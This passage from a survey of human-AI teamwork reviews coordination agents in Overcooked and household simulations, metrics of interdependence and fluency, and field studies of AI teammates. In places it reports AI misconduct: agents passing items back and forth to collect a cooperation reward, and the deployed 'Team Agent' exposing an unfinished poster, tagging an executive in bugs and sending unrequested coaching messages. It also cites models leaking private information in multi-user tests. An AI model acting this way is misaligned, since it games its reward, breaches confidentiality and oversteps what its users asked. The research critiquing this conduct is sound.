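An agent trained with many partners can still coordinate badly with a person whose preferences none of those partners shared. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which onion soup is more efficient than tomato soup. Partners trained to maximise the score all cook onion soup, so an agent trained only with them disrupts the plan of a person who prefers tomato soup. The remedy is to add training partners with preferences that the score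 doesn't reward.

Researchers can also search for conventions that clash. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) builds a pool of partners that play well with copies of themselves but badly with each other, and trains an agent to work with all of them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, this agent scored higher with people than an expert human partner did, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). In situations where the conventions differed, the one found by ordinary self-play matched people's behaviour best half of the time, and one of the others matched it best the rest of the time.

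Most of these agents played in the same kitchen they trained in, which is unrealistic for a household robot. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* varies both the partners and the kitchens. It trains six partners across thousands of computer-generated kitchens, then trains a new agent with them in similarly varied kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner.

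In the test, 73 people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens that it had not trained in. Four of the other agents had trained in exactly those kitchens, but this agent still earned the highest average score, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The agents trained in a single kitchen failed when the researchers tested them without people in 100 other new kitchens.

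The agent's partners were no more varied than those of earlier methods. On one measure of how differently partners behaved in the same situation, they averaged 0.30, compared with 0.43 for the pool of clashing conventions. So a wider range of partners can't explain the improvement, which more likely comes from the varied kitchens and the prediction task. The agent also adjusts to its partner's skill. With a competent partner, it puts its onion in the nearest pot and relies on the partner to add another. With a weak partner, it uses the onion to complete a different pot, so that at least one soup gets started.

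In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) also argue that partner variety alone isn't enough, especially in larger teams. Their method rewards an agent during training for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. They tested it with ten people who each formed a two-member team with an agent, and ten pairs who each formed a three-member team with one. It significantly outscored both rival methods in one of three kitchens for the two-member teams and in a different kitchen for the three-member teams.

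The game in that study waited for everyone's move before advancing, which removed much of the time pressure. The results are evidence that the agent fits into a team's plan, but not that it can do so at the speed of a real kitchen.

### A good score from an unpopular partner

A team's score doesn't measure whether people want to play with the agent again. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had people play with two agents, one that followed rules written by programmers and one that had learned by a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. The scores didn't differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent on nearly every question and generally viewed the learned one negatively.

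Higher scores haven't fully solved this problem. The people in Sheng and Paleja's study trusted their machine teammates less than their human ones. A score also can't show who did the work, since a person may get a good result by working around an unhelpful partner.

### One onion across a counter

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Helping Whom?*, measure whether one party's actions make use of the other's. They describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and its effects. Two actions by different parties are *interdependent* when the earlier one makes true something that the later one requires:

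add(aⱼ, t) ⊆ pre(aᵢ, t + k), where i ≠ j.

Here add(aⱼ, t) is what party j's action makes true at time t, and pre(aᵢ, t + k) is what party i's action needs k steps later. Suppose Ines plays Overcooked with an agent and passes it an onion:

| Action | Must be true beforehand | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| Ines puts an onion on the counter | Ines holds an onion, and the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter |
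| The agent picks it up | The onion is on the counter, and the agent's hands are free | The agent holds the onion |
| The agent puts it in the pot | The agent holds the onion, and the pot has room | The onion is in the pot |

The agent can pick up the onion only because Ines put it there, so these two actions form one interdependence. To count as *constructive*, the interdependence must leave the onion in a state that is part of the goal, in this case a soup that somebody serves. The onion also mustn't go in a circle, so the exchange doesn't count if the agent puts the onion back and Ines takes it again.

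If the agent ignores the onion and fetches its own, the number of interdependencies stays at zero. Biswas and colleagues record Ines's move separately, as an attempt to start an exchange that the agent didn't take up.

The study tested four agents, all trained with pools of varied partners. FCP is fictitious co-play, HSP adds partners with preferences, MEP rewards unusual behaviour in the pool, and COLE is another method for preparing an agent for unfamiliar partners. The games took place in two Overcooked kitchens. In Forced Coordination, cooks have to pass things over the counter, while in Counter Circuit passing is optional but faster.

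Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. The table gives averages per game.

| Agent | Score, passing optional | Constructive exchanges | Attempts ignored | Score, passing required | Constructive exchanges | Attempts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
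| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In the kitchen where passing was optional, COLE and its human partners made nearly four soups with fewer than two constructive exchanges. Each soup was worth 20 points and took three onions, so they used more than eleven onions. The score correlated strongly with the number of constructive exchanges where passing was required (r = 0.81), but only weakly where it was optional (r = 0.19).

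It is even clearer how little the score can tell us when the agents play with copies of themselves. In the optional kitchen, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE averaged 10.2 constructive exchanges and HSP only 1.8.

Each agent also played with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter. COLE's team made 0.6 constructive exchanges per game, compared with the roughly 4.4 it would have made if COLE had done its part. HSP and FCP ignored every onion, and their teams scored nothing.

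The strong correlation is weaker evidence for the measure than it looks, because in Forced Coordination ingredients have to cross the counter before anyone can serve a soup, so a team that serves more soups must pass more things. The measure may also overstate the share of attempts ignored, because people sometimes put an onion down just to free their hands. But the agents ignored far more attempts when passing was optional, and the scripted cook's onions were certainly meant for the agents.

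### Is it a fault to work separately?

Two people who clean different rooms have almost no constructive exchanges, but they may finish sooner than two who keep handing each other the mop, so having few exchanges isn't necessarily bad teamwork. The measure also ties every exchange to an object, so it misses some kinds of cooperation, such as a cook stepping aside to let another through.

Low interdependence is a fault when it makes the result worse or when a partner tries to cooperate and gets no response. Both happened in Counter Circuit, where the agents took a slower route to the soup and people whose onions went unused wasted their effort.

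People may then sensibly stop trying. Suppose that passing an onion saves s seconds if the agent takes it and loses l seconds if the agent doesn't. With a probability p that the agent takes it, passing is worthwhile when

p × s > (1 − p) × l.

The COLE agent accepted about 30 per cent of people's attempts to pass, so passing is worth trying only if a successful pass saves more than 2.3 times what a failed attempt loses. For the FCP agent, it has to save about 62 times as much. A low number of exchanges may therefore mean that the person gave up on the agent after a minute.

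Biswas and colleagues added the measure to the training reward, giving agents 0.3 points for each unit of constructive interdependence. The agents cooperated more and their task scores stayed about the same, so cooperation needn't reduce the score, though the extra exchanges didn't produce more soup. The experiment was preliminary, and the researchers report only training results, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer these agents.

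Rewarding cooperation directly can also go wrong. When Sheng and Paleja rewarded handovers in a comparison experiment, agents sometimes passed things back and forth to collect the reward. Biswas and colleagues' rule against circular exchanges should prevent the simplest version of this.

### Fluency

In physical work, it matters whether the partners' actions fit together in time. The roboticist Guy Hoffman calls this *fluency*. His paper *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2019) describes four ways to measure it, usually as shares of total task time.

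Suppose a robot takes 20 seconds to fetch each of two parts, and a person takes 18 seconds to fit each one. The robot delivers the parts at 20 and 40 seconds. The person starts fitting each part two seconds after it arrives, so the job ends at 60 seconds.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | The person isn't working | 24 seconds, or 40% |
| Robot idle time | The robot isn't working | 20 seconds, or 33% |
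| Concurrent activity | Both are working at once | 18 seconds, or 30% |
| Functional delay | Time between the end of one party's action and the start of the other's | 4 seconds, or 7% |

Functional delay can be negative if one party starts before the other has finished, for example when someone reaches for a part while the robot is still holding it out.

These figures need interpretation. Most of the person's idle time in the example comes from waiting for the first part, which a smoother handover wouldn't change. A robot can also reduce its own idle time by fetching things nobody needs. A person doing heavy work may welcome the 24 seconds of rest.

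### Legible motion

A person can start sooner if they can tell early what the robot will do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out.

Suppose a robot reaches for the left of two mugs close together. A straight reach is predictable, but for the first half of the movement it could be heading for either mug. If the robot swings its arm out to the left, the path is less direct, but the goal is clear almost at once.

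One can score legibility by asking how probable the true goal G looks at each moment, and giving early moments more weight:

Legibility = Σ wₜ × P(G | path up to t) / Σ wₜ.

Suppose four moments have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the probabilities for the straight reach are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, its legibility is 6.4 / 10 = 0.64. If those for the curved reach are 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, its legibility is 0.77. The curved reach takes longer, so it is worth using only if somebody is watching and needs to know what the robot is reaching for.

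Agents also have to predict people's movements. The agent that trained in varied kitchens predicted its human partners' next moves better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. The researchers suggest that skilled players are easier to predict. If so, an agent will tend to be worse at predicting beginners, who may need its help most.

### Moving furniture together

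Overcooked leaves out most of the physical difficulty. A cook moves one square at a time, and handing over an onion takes no skill. *Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a two-dimensional simulation in which objects have shape, size and mass. A person and an agent move the objects to a target area, sometimes through narrow passages. Either can move small objects alone, medium ones move faster with two, and large ones need both. The agent chooses an action ten times a second.

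Besides the share of objects delivered, the researchers measure how the two work together. *Waiting time* adds up the periods when one of them is holding a medium or large object and needs the other's help. *Action consistency* measures whether they push in compatible directions:

AC = average over time of |(f₁ + f₂) · d| / (|f₁| + |f₂|),

where f₁ and f₂ are their forces and d is a direction of length 1 along the line between them. If both push with a force of 10 in the same direction along that line, the result is 20 / 20 = 1. If one pushes with 10 and the other pushes back with 4, it is 6 / 14, or about 0.43. Two equal and opposite forces give 0.

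High action consistency doesn't guarantee progress, since two partners who push together into a wall also score 1. As written, the formula also gives 0 to partners who stand side by side and push straight ahead together, because their force is at right angles to the line between them. It therefore makes sense to read the score alongside the distance the objects have moved.

Kang and colleagues collected over 1,000 demonstrations from 36 students working in pairs. Their method, BASS, recombines parts of these demonstrations to create new but compatible partner behaviour. While playing, the agent considers four possible actions, predicts what its partner will do and where the objects will end up, and chooses the action that brings the objects closest to the target. In a study with 32 people, the researchers compared it with an agent that imitated the demonstrations without these additions.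 These are the results on maps with familiar objects:

| | Imitation only | BASS |
|---|---|---|
| Objects delivered, weighted by size | 39% | 65% |
| Waiting time (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Action consistency | 0.81 | 0.91 |

In the recordings, the rate at which the agent failed to let go of an object during a handover fell from 80 to 34 per cent with BASS, but the rate at which it failed to come when its partner needed help fell only from 69 to 56 per cent. In one example, a person slowly drags a heavy item while the agent goes off to collect small ones. The agent seems to have learned how to carry things with a person better than when to help.

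The training methods that work in Overcooked may not transfer well to this setting. On one map, an agent trained with clashing conventions delivered 63 per cent with familiar simulated partners and 38 per cent with unfamiliar ones, while BASS delivered 79 and 71 per cent. Kang and colleagues think the detailed rewards needed to train agents in a continuous space make them all move in much the same way, even when they choose different routes. But on another map, BASS also dropped sharply with unfamiliar partners, from 60 to 39 per cent.

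### Sharing the housework

Household tasks last longer, and the partners can't always see each other. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) contains 100,000 tasks set in 60 simulated houses. Some have steps that must be done in a particular order, such as clearing the dining table before setting it, and some include steps that the robot can't do, such as washing dishes. The 129 participants worked alone, with another person who controlled the robot, or with a robot controlled by a language model.

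| Team | Tasks completed | Average steps | Share of work done by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Person and robot with a large model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and robot with a small, specially trained model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

A second person cut the number of steps by about 22 per cent. The robot with the small model increased it by 13 per cent, and the one with the large model increased it by 40 per cent. The small model did better partly because it chose actions 8.6 times as fast, and in real time a prompt, ordinary decision can be better than a good one made late.

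Most of the delay in teams with a robot must have come after the search for objects, when the person and the robot had to divide the work and keep track of what was done. Useless actions don't explain the delay, since they made up 12 to 13 per cent of the actions in these teams and 15 per cent in teams of two people. The search wasn't the main problem either, at least with the small model, since the team using it picked up its first object sooner than a person working alone.

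Tests without people also suggest that coordination was the difficulty. A second body saved steps only when one language model controlled both bodies and did not have to work out what a partner was doing. One model controlling a single body needed 2,519 steps on average. Two models controlling one body each needed 3,295, and one model controlling both needed 2,298.

Much of this doesn't show in the success rates. With a simulated partner, the robots completed only about 70 per cent of the tasks. Chang and colleagues attribute the higher rate with real partners to people's ability to adapt to the robot's mistakes. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 from 2024, so newer ones may well plan better and respond faster.

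People may welcome a robot even if it slows the work down. With the small model, the person did 74 per cent of the work instead of all of it, but the job took 13 per cent longer. The person might accept that if they could sit down when they weren't working, but probably not if they spent that time waiting in a doorway for the robot to move.

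## What does an agent do to the people who work beside it?

Suppose Paul would have needed ten minutes to update the table himself on Thursday, and asking the agent took him one. The agent saved him nine minutes, but Ines lost fifteen, so together they lost six minutes. If their firm wanted to know whether the agent was useful, it would probably ask Paul, since he uses it, and he would say yes.

We should judge an agent's collaboration partly by its effects on colleagues and bystanders. The person who asks for something usually notices the benefit, but the agent's work may also burden people who didn't ask for it, each too slightly to complain. Some harms, such as colleagues talking to each other less, wouldn't show up in anyone's working hours.

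### An agent in more than twenty teams

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that Google developers had placed in working teams at the company, whereas most studies of AI teammates put strangers together for an hour. "Team Agent" had its own account, and a team could give it the same access to chats, documents, code and bug reports as a human colleague. People could call on it, but it also filed bugs, scheduled meetings, commented on documents and sent private messages without being asked. It was instructed to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate.

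Over five months, more than 20 teams used the agent. The deployment produced more than 41,000 conversational turns, about a quarter of them the agent's. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, including 11 software engineers.

Many of the problems participants described came from things a team knows but never writes down. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, and cited old or speculative notes as settled policy. When two versions of a document differed, it treated the difference as a contradiction and left comments asking for corrections. One participant recalled a morning when many developers interrupted their work to deal with a batch of these comments. The agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened.

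The agent tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, which an executive would not be expected to fix. Another participant had an unfinished poster in the team folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the participant said it was looking good, and the agent posted the link for everyone to see.

In group chats, the agent offered to mediate between people who weren't in conflict. When colleagues were only adding points of view, it suggested they meet to discuss their differences, and they had to turn down a meeting none of them had wanted.

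A reply from the agent could also stop people from helping each other. When somebody asks for help in a chat, an answer normally tells the others that the problem is in hand. One participant said that colleagues now kept quiet because they took the agent's reaction for help, though it wasn't helping at all. Suppose a colleague would have solved the problem 80 per cent of the time, but does so only 30 per cent of the time once an unhelpful agent has replied. If the agent solves a share a of the problems itself, the person gets help with probability

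a + (1 − a) × 0.3.

This reaches 0.8 only when a is about 0.71. An agent that solved half of the problems would look useful in its own records, but people would get less help than before.

### What people valued, and what divided them

Some participants thought the agent's benefits outweighed these drawbacks, and one called it a lifesaver. They used it to keep track of changing projects, pass information between teams and take over administrative work. It once retrieved a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the document. It also found a bug in a way that one participant thought no person would have tried. When two people were monopolising a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded them to move to a side thread.

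People disagreed more sharply about the agent's sociable manner. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, and a member of that team trusted it more because it seemed to understand them as people. Others disliked its jokes, praise and emojis, and one said they had never imagined it would try to be their friend.

The private messages about tone caused the most discomfort. Team Agent's coaching function, meant to encourage healthy communication, objected to a sarcastic joke that it had taken seriously. One participant felt they had to be positive all the time to avoid its complaints. Another suspected that their team was using the chat less, and some people moved sensitive conversations to spaces without the agent. The agent collected and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems did, according to Qadri and colleagues, but those systems don't comment on what people write.

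Several participants thought the agent should have earned its autonomy, like a junior employee who gets harder tasks after doing easy ones well. One team limited it to low-stakes work in an internal chat, where they could correct its mistakes. This approach has the same weakness as the gradual extension of autonomy described earlier. Participants noticed that the agent could be very good at debugging and still get social norms wrong, a combination they rarely saw in people. Correct bug reports are therefore poor evidence that it knows when to contact a vice-president.

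The interviews can't show how common any of this was. The researchers chose people with both positive and negative attitudes, and 8 of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less. All worked at one technology company, where people are probably more willing to experiment than elsewhere. They described what they remembered and felt, so nobody knows whether the team that seemed to use its chat less really did. Team Agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but the interviewers had no part in building the agent, and the developers saw only the final findings and anonymised quotations. Participants still made many complaints about the agent, even if this arrangement favoured it.

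### A talkative member in a group of students

Unlike the interviews, an experiment can compare groups with and without an AI member. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), Nia Nixon of the University of California, Irvine, and her colleagues gave 33 small groups of undergraduates about 18 minutes to discuss a dilemma in a text chat. Each group had to decide whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded near a summit with a storm approaching. Midway, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students each, and the other 16 had two students and an AI system called "Clever Lamarr", which ran on a small Google model with instructions to behave like a peer.

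SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) reports that the AI talked more than either student in all 16 groups, but its messages contained less new information than theirs. The researchers also measured how much each student took up what others had said (responsivity) and how much others took up what that student had said (social impact).

| Students' average | Three students | Two students and the AI |
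|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| Social impact | 0.099 | 0.068 |
| Sense of belonging | 5.27 | 4.58 |

Both communication scores were about a third lower in the groups with the AI. The difference in belonging was borderline statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, while the drop in students' sense of having an equal voice was clearly significant. Students took up the AI's contributions about as much as each other's.

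The comparison has a serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. Students in the AI groups had one human partner instead of two, and smaller groups may behave differently whether or not an AI is present. Two further comparisons would help, one with pairs of students without an AI and one with groups of three students in which one talks too much. Without the second, it is hard to tell whether the harm comes from having an AI in the group or from having any member who talks too much.

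In the AI groups, students felt less valued the more the AI talked (r = −0.52). With 16 groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly −0.81 to −0.03, so the true association could be very strong or almost absent. In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, Graffius (2026) points out that the researchers didn't vary how much the AI talked. He reads the experiment as evidence about one talkative persona in newly formed groups, and doubts that it supports a general claim about AI teammates.

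Another experiment gives some reason for that caution. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), learners sent about as many messages, and shared the conversation about as equally, with a supportive or contrarian AI teammate as without one. But the experiment counted messages and words, so it can't rule out that people responded to each other less.

### What carries over to agents that act

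Clever Lamarr could only talk. Team Agent also acted on bug trackers, calendars and documents, but it still worked mainly in chat. If an agent edits files without posting messages, limiting how much it says would not help Ines.

But crowding out can happen without any talk. If Paul had asked Ines instead of the agent for the new table, she would have known that the old one was about to change. People learn a good deal about each other's work from such requests, and an agent that fulfils them takes away that chance to learn.

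*AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes a Harvard Business Review article about a survey of more than a thousand desk workers. Workers who more often asked an AI when they could have asked a colleague tended to report less trust within the team and poorer coordination. It is unclear which caused which, because people who already find their colleagues unhelpful have more reason to ask an AI.

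An AI's influence on a group can also last beyond its own contributions. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI changed how people then dealt with each other, including the words they shared and what they paid attention to. An agent that drafts most of a team's documents might have a similar influence even if it never joins the chat, though the experiments didn't test that.

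### Does the friction pass?

Any new colleague makes mistakes in the first weeks, and a team needs time to adjust. One of Team Agent's users made this argument, calling the problems a learning curve they could live with. Studies that last an afternoon, or interviews with people in their first week, may record problems that would soon disappear.

The mountain-rescue experiment found no sign that the negative effect grew or shrank during the discussion, but 18 minutes is too short to test the argument. A longer study from the same laboratory, *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), followed 17 student teams through five weekly sessions, each with about ten minutes of chat. Of the students, 48 agreed to the use of their data. Every team worked with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy, which could only chat, decided for itself when to contribute, and was limited to about 30 per cent of turns.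 In nine teams it played a "cognitive" role, questioning quick agreement. In the other eight it played a "supportive" role, inviting quiet members to speak and pointing out contributions that others had overlooked.

After each session, students rated how helpful the AI was and how well the team had combined ideas, built on them and dealt with disagreements. The researchers left out the third session because of a technical fault. In the other four:

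- Students always rated the supportive agent less helpful than the cognitive one.
- Teams with the supportive agent at first rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did, but rated it higher by the last session.
- Students' trust in AI before the course didn't predict their helpfulness ratings, which rose in sessions where the agent said more.

An evaluation after the first session would have favoured the cognitive agent on both measures and missed the later change. To that extent, the study supports calls for patience. But it doesn't show that students came to like the supportive agent, which some called an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man".

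It is also unclear whether the agent caused the improvement. Teams that found the agent less helpful tended to improve more (r = 0.64), so they may have grown closer by putting up with it together. Similarly, in the 2024 version of *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, groups with an unhelpful, robotic-sounding AI showed the strongest cohesion, judging by their use of pronouns. Every team in the five-week study had an AI, so nobody can say whether the students would have collaborated better without Alex Ivy.

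Students rated the agent as more helpful when it said more, but students in the mountain-rescue groups felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation. A company that adjusts its agent to raise user ratings could therefore make it more talkative and harm the group without noticing.

Some friction probably fades with time. A team can learn that the agent's emojis mean nothing, and the agent can learn which files are drafts. Other problems may only become less visible. If people move their frank discussions to a private chat, they stop complaining about the agent, but the shared chat loses part of its purpose. Fewer complaints are therefore a good sign only if people still use the shared chat as they did before.

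### When to interrupt

In a group, one message takes up several people's attention. If it saves one person b seconds and takes each of n readers a seconds to read, it is worthwhile only when

b > n × a.

In the folder, a message that takes ten seconds to read has to save Paul and Ines more than 20 seconds in total. In a channel with 1,500 members, it has to save more than 15,000 seconds, or over four hours. This is an upper limit, because people can skim a chat message or leave it for later, as *Jarvis* (2026) notes in comparing chat with speech. An agent that speaks aloud in a meeting interrupts everyone at once. By the same calculation, Team Agent's nudge in the large channel was reasonable, because every further message between the two people would also have gone to 1,500 readers.

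*ProACT* (2026) treats silence as one of the agent's choices at every turn. The agent should speak only if there is evidence of a breakdown that its message could help repair, and stay silent when the group is making progress or already repairing the problem itself. Team Agent's offers to mediate would fail this test. Progress is hard to recognise because a lively debate can look much like a quarrel in a chat log.

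Outsiders can't easily judge when an agent should have spoken, so *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) asked the participants in real conversations. It accepts several moments as suitable and treats lasting disagreement between participants as real variation instead of error. This suggests letting team members set how often the agent contributes, since no single setting will suit everyone.

Edits and comments interrupt people too if each one triggers a notification. Team Agent could have sent the document's owner a single list of all the version differences, and the owner would have seen at once that they weren't errors.

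### What an agent may disclose

An agent often has access to more than any one of the people it works with, so it needs a rule about what it may pass on. A simple one compares audiences. Suppose the agent learns something in a space whose members form the group A. It may repeat this in a space with members B only if

B ⊆ A,

that is, if everyone in B was already in A. The rule would stop the agent from repeating the leads' discussions to the whole team, or a 20-person team's plans to 1,500 people, which were two of the participants' worries.

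It wouldn't have protected the poster, because everybody on the team could already open the folder, though they had no reason to look there. So the agent also has to consider whether the author has presented the work as ready, and ask if it can't tell.

A rule against using one-to-one conversations in group chats can be too strict. Team Agent's developers set this rule for their agent, and some participants found it limiting. One said that a good programme manager uses what people say in private to guide a project without repeating it.

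An agent can reveal a secret by acting on it. If Ines privately tells the agent that the client may cancel next year's contract, and the agent then removes next year's forecast from the report, Paul may guess why. To keep the secret, the agent must either leave the forecast alone or ask Ines what it may change.

A model may not keep to a written rule about confidentiality. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models with simulated users who had different roles and access rights, and found that privacy violations increased as conversations went on. When an agent works for people who aren't allowed to see confidential material, keeping that material out of its context is safer, though it makes the agent less useful to them.

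### Whose instructions count

One participant compared Team Agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. Language models have little preparation for this. Yang and colleagues point out that developers normally train them on conversations with one user. When several people write to the same agent, the software usually merges their messages into a single user's turn, with each sender's name added as text.

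Yang and colleagues describe the agent's problem as choosing the permitted action a that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a),

where Uᵢ is how good the action is for person i and wᵢ is that person's priority. As in the earlier rule for acting and asking, permissions come before any weighing of benefits. In one test, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks the agent to continue, and the agent has to follow the person with more authority. Leading models frequently failed to keep their priorities stable in such conflicts.

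These tests supply the ranking in advance, and *Harness-MU* (2026) likewise gives each user a fixed level in a strict hierarchy. Neither helps much with Paul and Ines, who are equals. Their authority has to depend on what the agent is about to change. Paul can decide about the summary and Ines about the analysis, but changing a table they both use requires both to agree or somebody above them to decide.

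Stopping the agent should take less authority than starting it. Ines can't know in advance every request that will affect her, and a pause usually does little harm, so she could have the right to stop any change to material she is using until she and Paul agree. She also needs to know that the stop has worked. When one Team Agent user told it to respond less often, it replied "Sure", but the user couldn't find out what had changed in its memory.

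### How people can consent or opt out

Team Agent's consent arrangements were unusually thorough on paper. Every team member signed an agreement before the agent joined. Teams could list the people it was allowed to start conversations with, remove it from a chat, or add "#NoAgent" to any message, document or bug that it shouldn't read.

Yet one participant didn't remember anyone agreeing to private messages, and another felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us". Qadri and colleagues note that the list depended on how a team's administrator set it up and explained it. A signature also means less if one person's refusal would keep the agent from the whole team, because few people want to be the one who says no. People who felt they had a say in the agent's introduction were more patient with its mistakes, so organisations themselves benefit from making refusal a real option.

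People have to remember "#NoAgent" each time they want privacy, so for sensitive subjects such as hiring, a space that the agent can't enter is easier to use correctly.

When an agent can edit files, the people working beside it also need a way to opt out of its actions. Ines might be happy for it to read her analysis but not to change the tables she relies on. A lock on those tables would give her that choice, provided the agent can't remove it at Paul's request.

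People outside a project usually haven't agreed to an agent's involvement, but its work can still affect them. The agent might change a spreadsheet that belongs to a colleague who isn't on the project, or email a client who may think a person wrote the message. They can't opt out if they don't know an agent is involved. The agent can at least say in the email that it wrote it and name a person who will answer replies, and it can leave the spreadsheet alone unless the owner has given permission.

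## Does the team do better than its members would alone?

An agent can leave Ines's tables alone and keep everybody's secrets, and Paul's report can still turn out worse than it would have without the agent. His firm can check by comparing their joint work with what either Paul or the agent produces alone, but it has to choose which of the two to use as the baseline.

### Three comparisons

Suppose the firm scores its reports from 0 to 100. Paul averages 60 alone, the agent averages 80 alone, and the two average 75 together.

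| Team compared with | Difference | What the firm might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Paul alone | +15 | The agent is a great help to Paul |
| The agent alone | −5 | Paul makes the agent's reports worse |
| The better of the two | −5 | The team is worse than its best member |

Researchers call a gain over the person alone *augmentation*. A gain over the better of the two is *complementarity*, or *synergy* in much of the literature:

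complementarity = T − max(P, A),

where T, P and A are the scores of the team, the person and the agent. In the example, the last two comparisons give the same answer because the agent is the stronger member. They can differ when the person is stronger. If Ines averages 85 alone and 82 with the agent, the team beats the agent by 2 points but falls short of Ines by 3.

The right comparison depends on what the firm can choose. If it would never let an agent write a report unsupervised, it only needs to know whether Paul does better with the agent than without it. If it is considering whether Paul is needed at all, it also has to test the agent alone. Either comparison is fair only if each side gets the same time and information. None of these scores includes the 15 minutes that Ines lost.

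### What experiments on advice found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people and AI working together with each working alone, using 106 experiments that had each measured all three conditions. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers expressed each of the 370 results as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

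| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than either alone. That gain could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between creation tasks and decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, is statistically significant.

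Comparing the team with the better of the two is also slightly harsh on the team. If a person and an AI system are equally good, whichever happens to score higher in the experiment becomes the baseline, so chance tends to set the baseline above what either would usually score alone.

Whether the team does better than its members would alone seems to depend a good deal on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI system that was right 73 per cent of the time in each. When classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI's advice. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with advice, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. This may be because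 people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI.

Both tasks left room for improvement. If the person's mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, at least one would have been right on 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the reviews. The people judging birds achieved most of that possible gain, while those judging reviews did worse than the AI alone.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results are much better evidence about advice than about an agent that edits a folder. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the true effect is positive or negative.

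The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, and only 10 studies gave at least some participants the right answer after each case.

When the AI explained its advice and people also learned the right answers, the team tended to do better than its better member alone (g = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). With explanations but no right answers, it did worse (g = −0.31). None of the studies randomly assigned this feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the results. Still, Paul works with the same agent every week and sometimes hears from the client about a wrong figure, so he has more opportunity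 to learn than most participants did.

Most of these experiments used older AI systems that didn't generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern for generative AI. People did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53), but the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The first figure comes from 1,955 results in 420 papers, and the second comes from 171 of those results, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone. So more than nine in ten of the results can't show whether the AI would have done better without the person.

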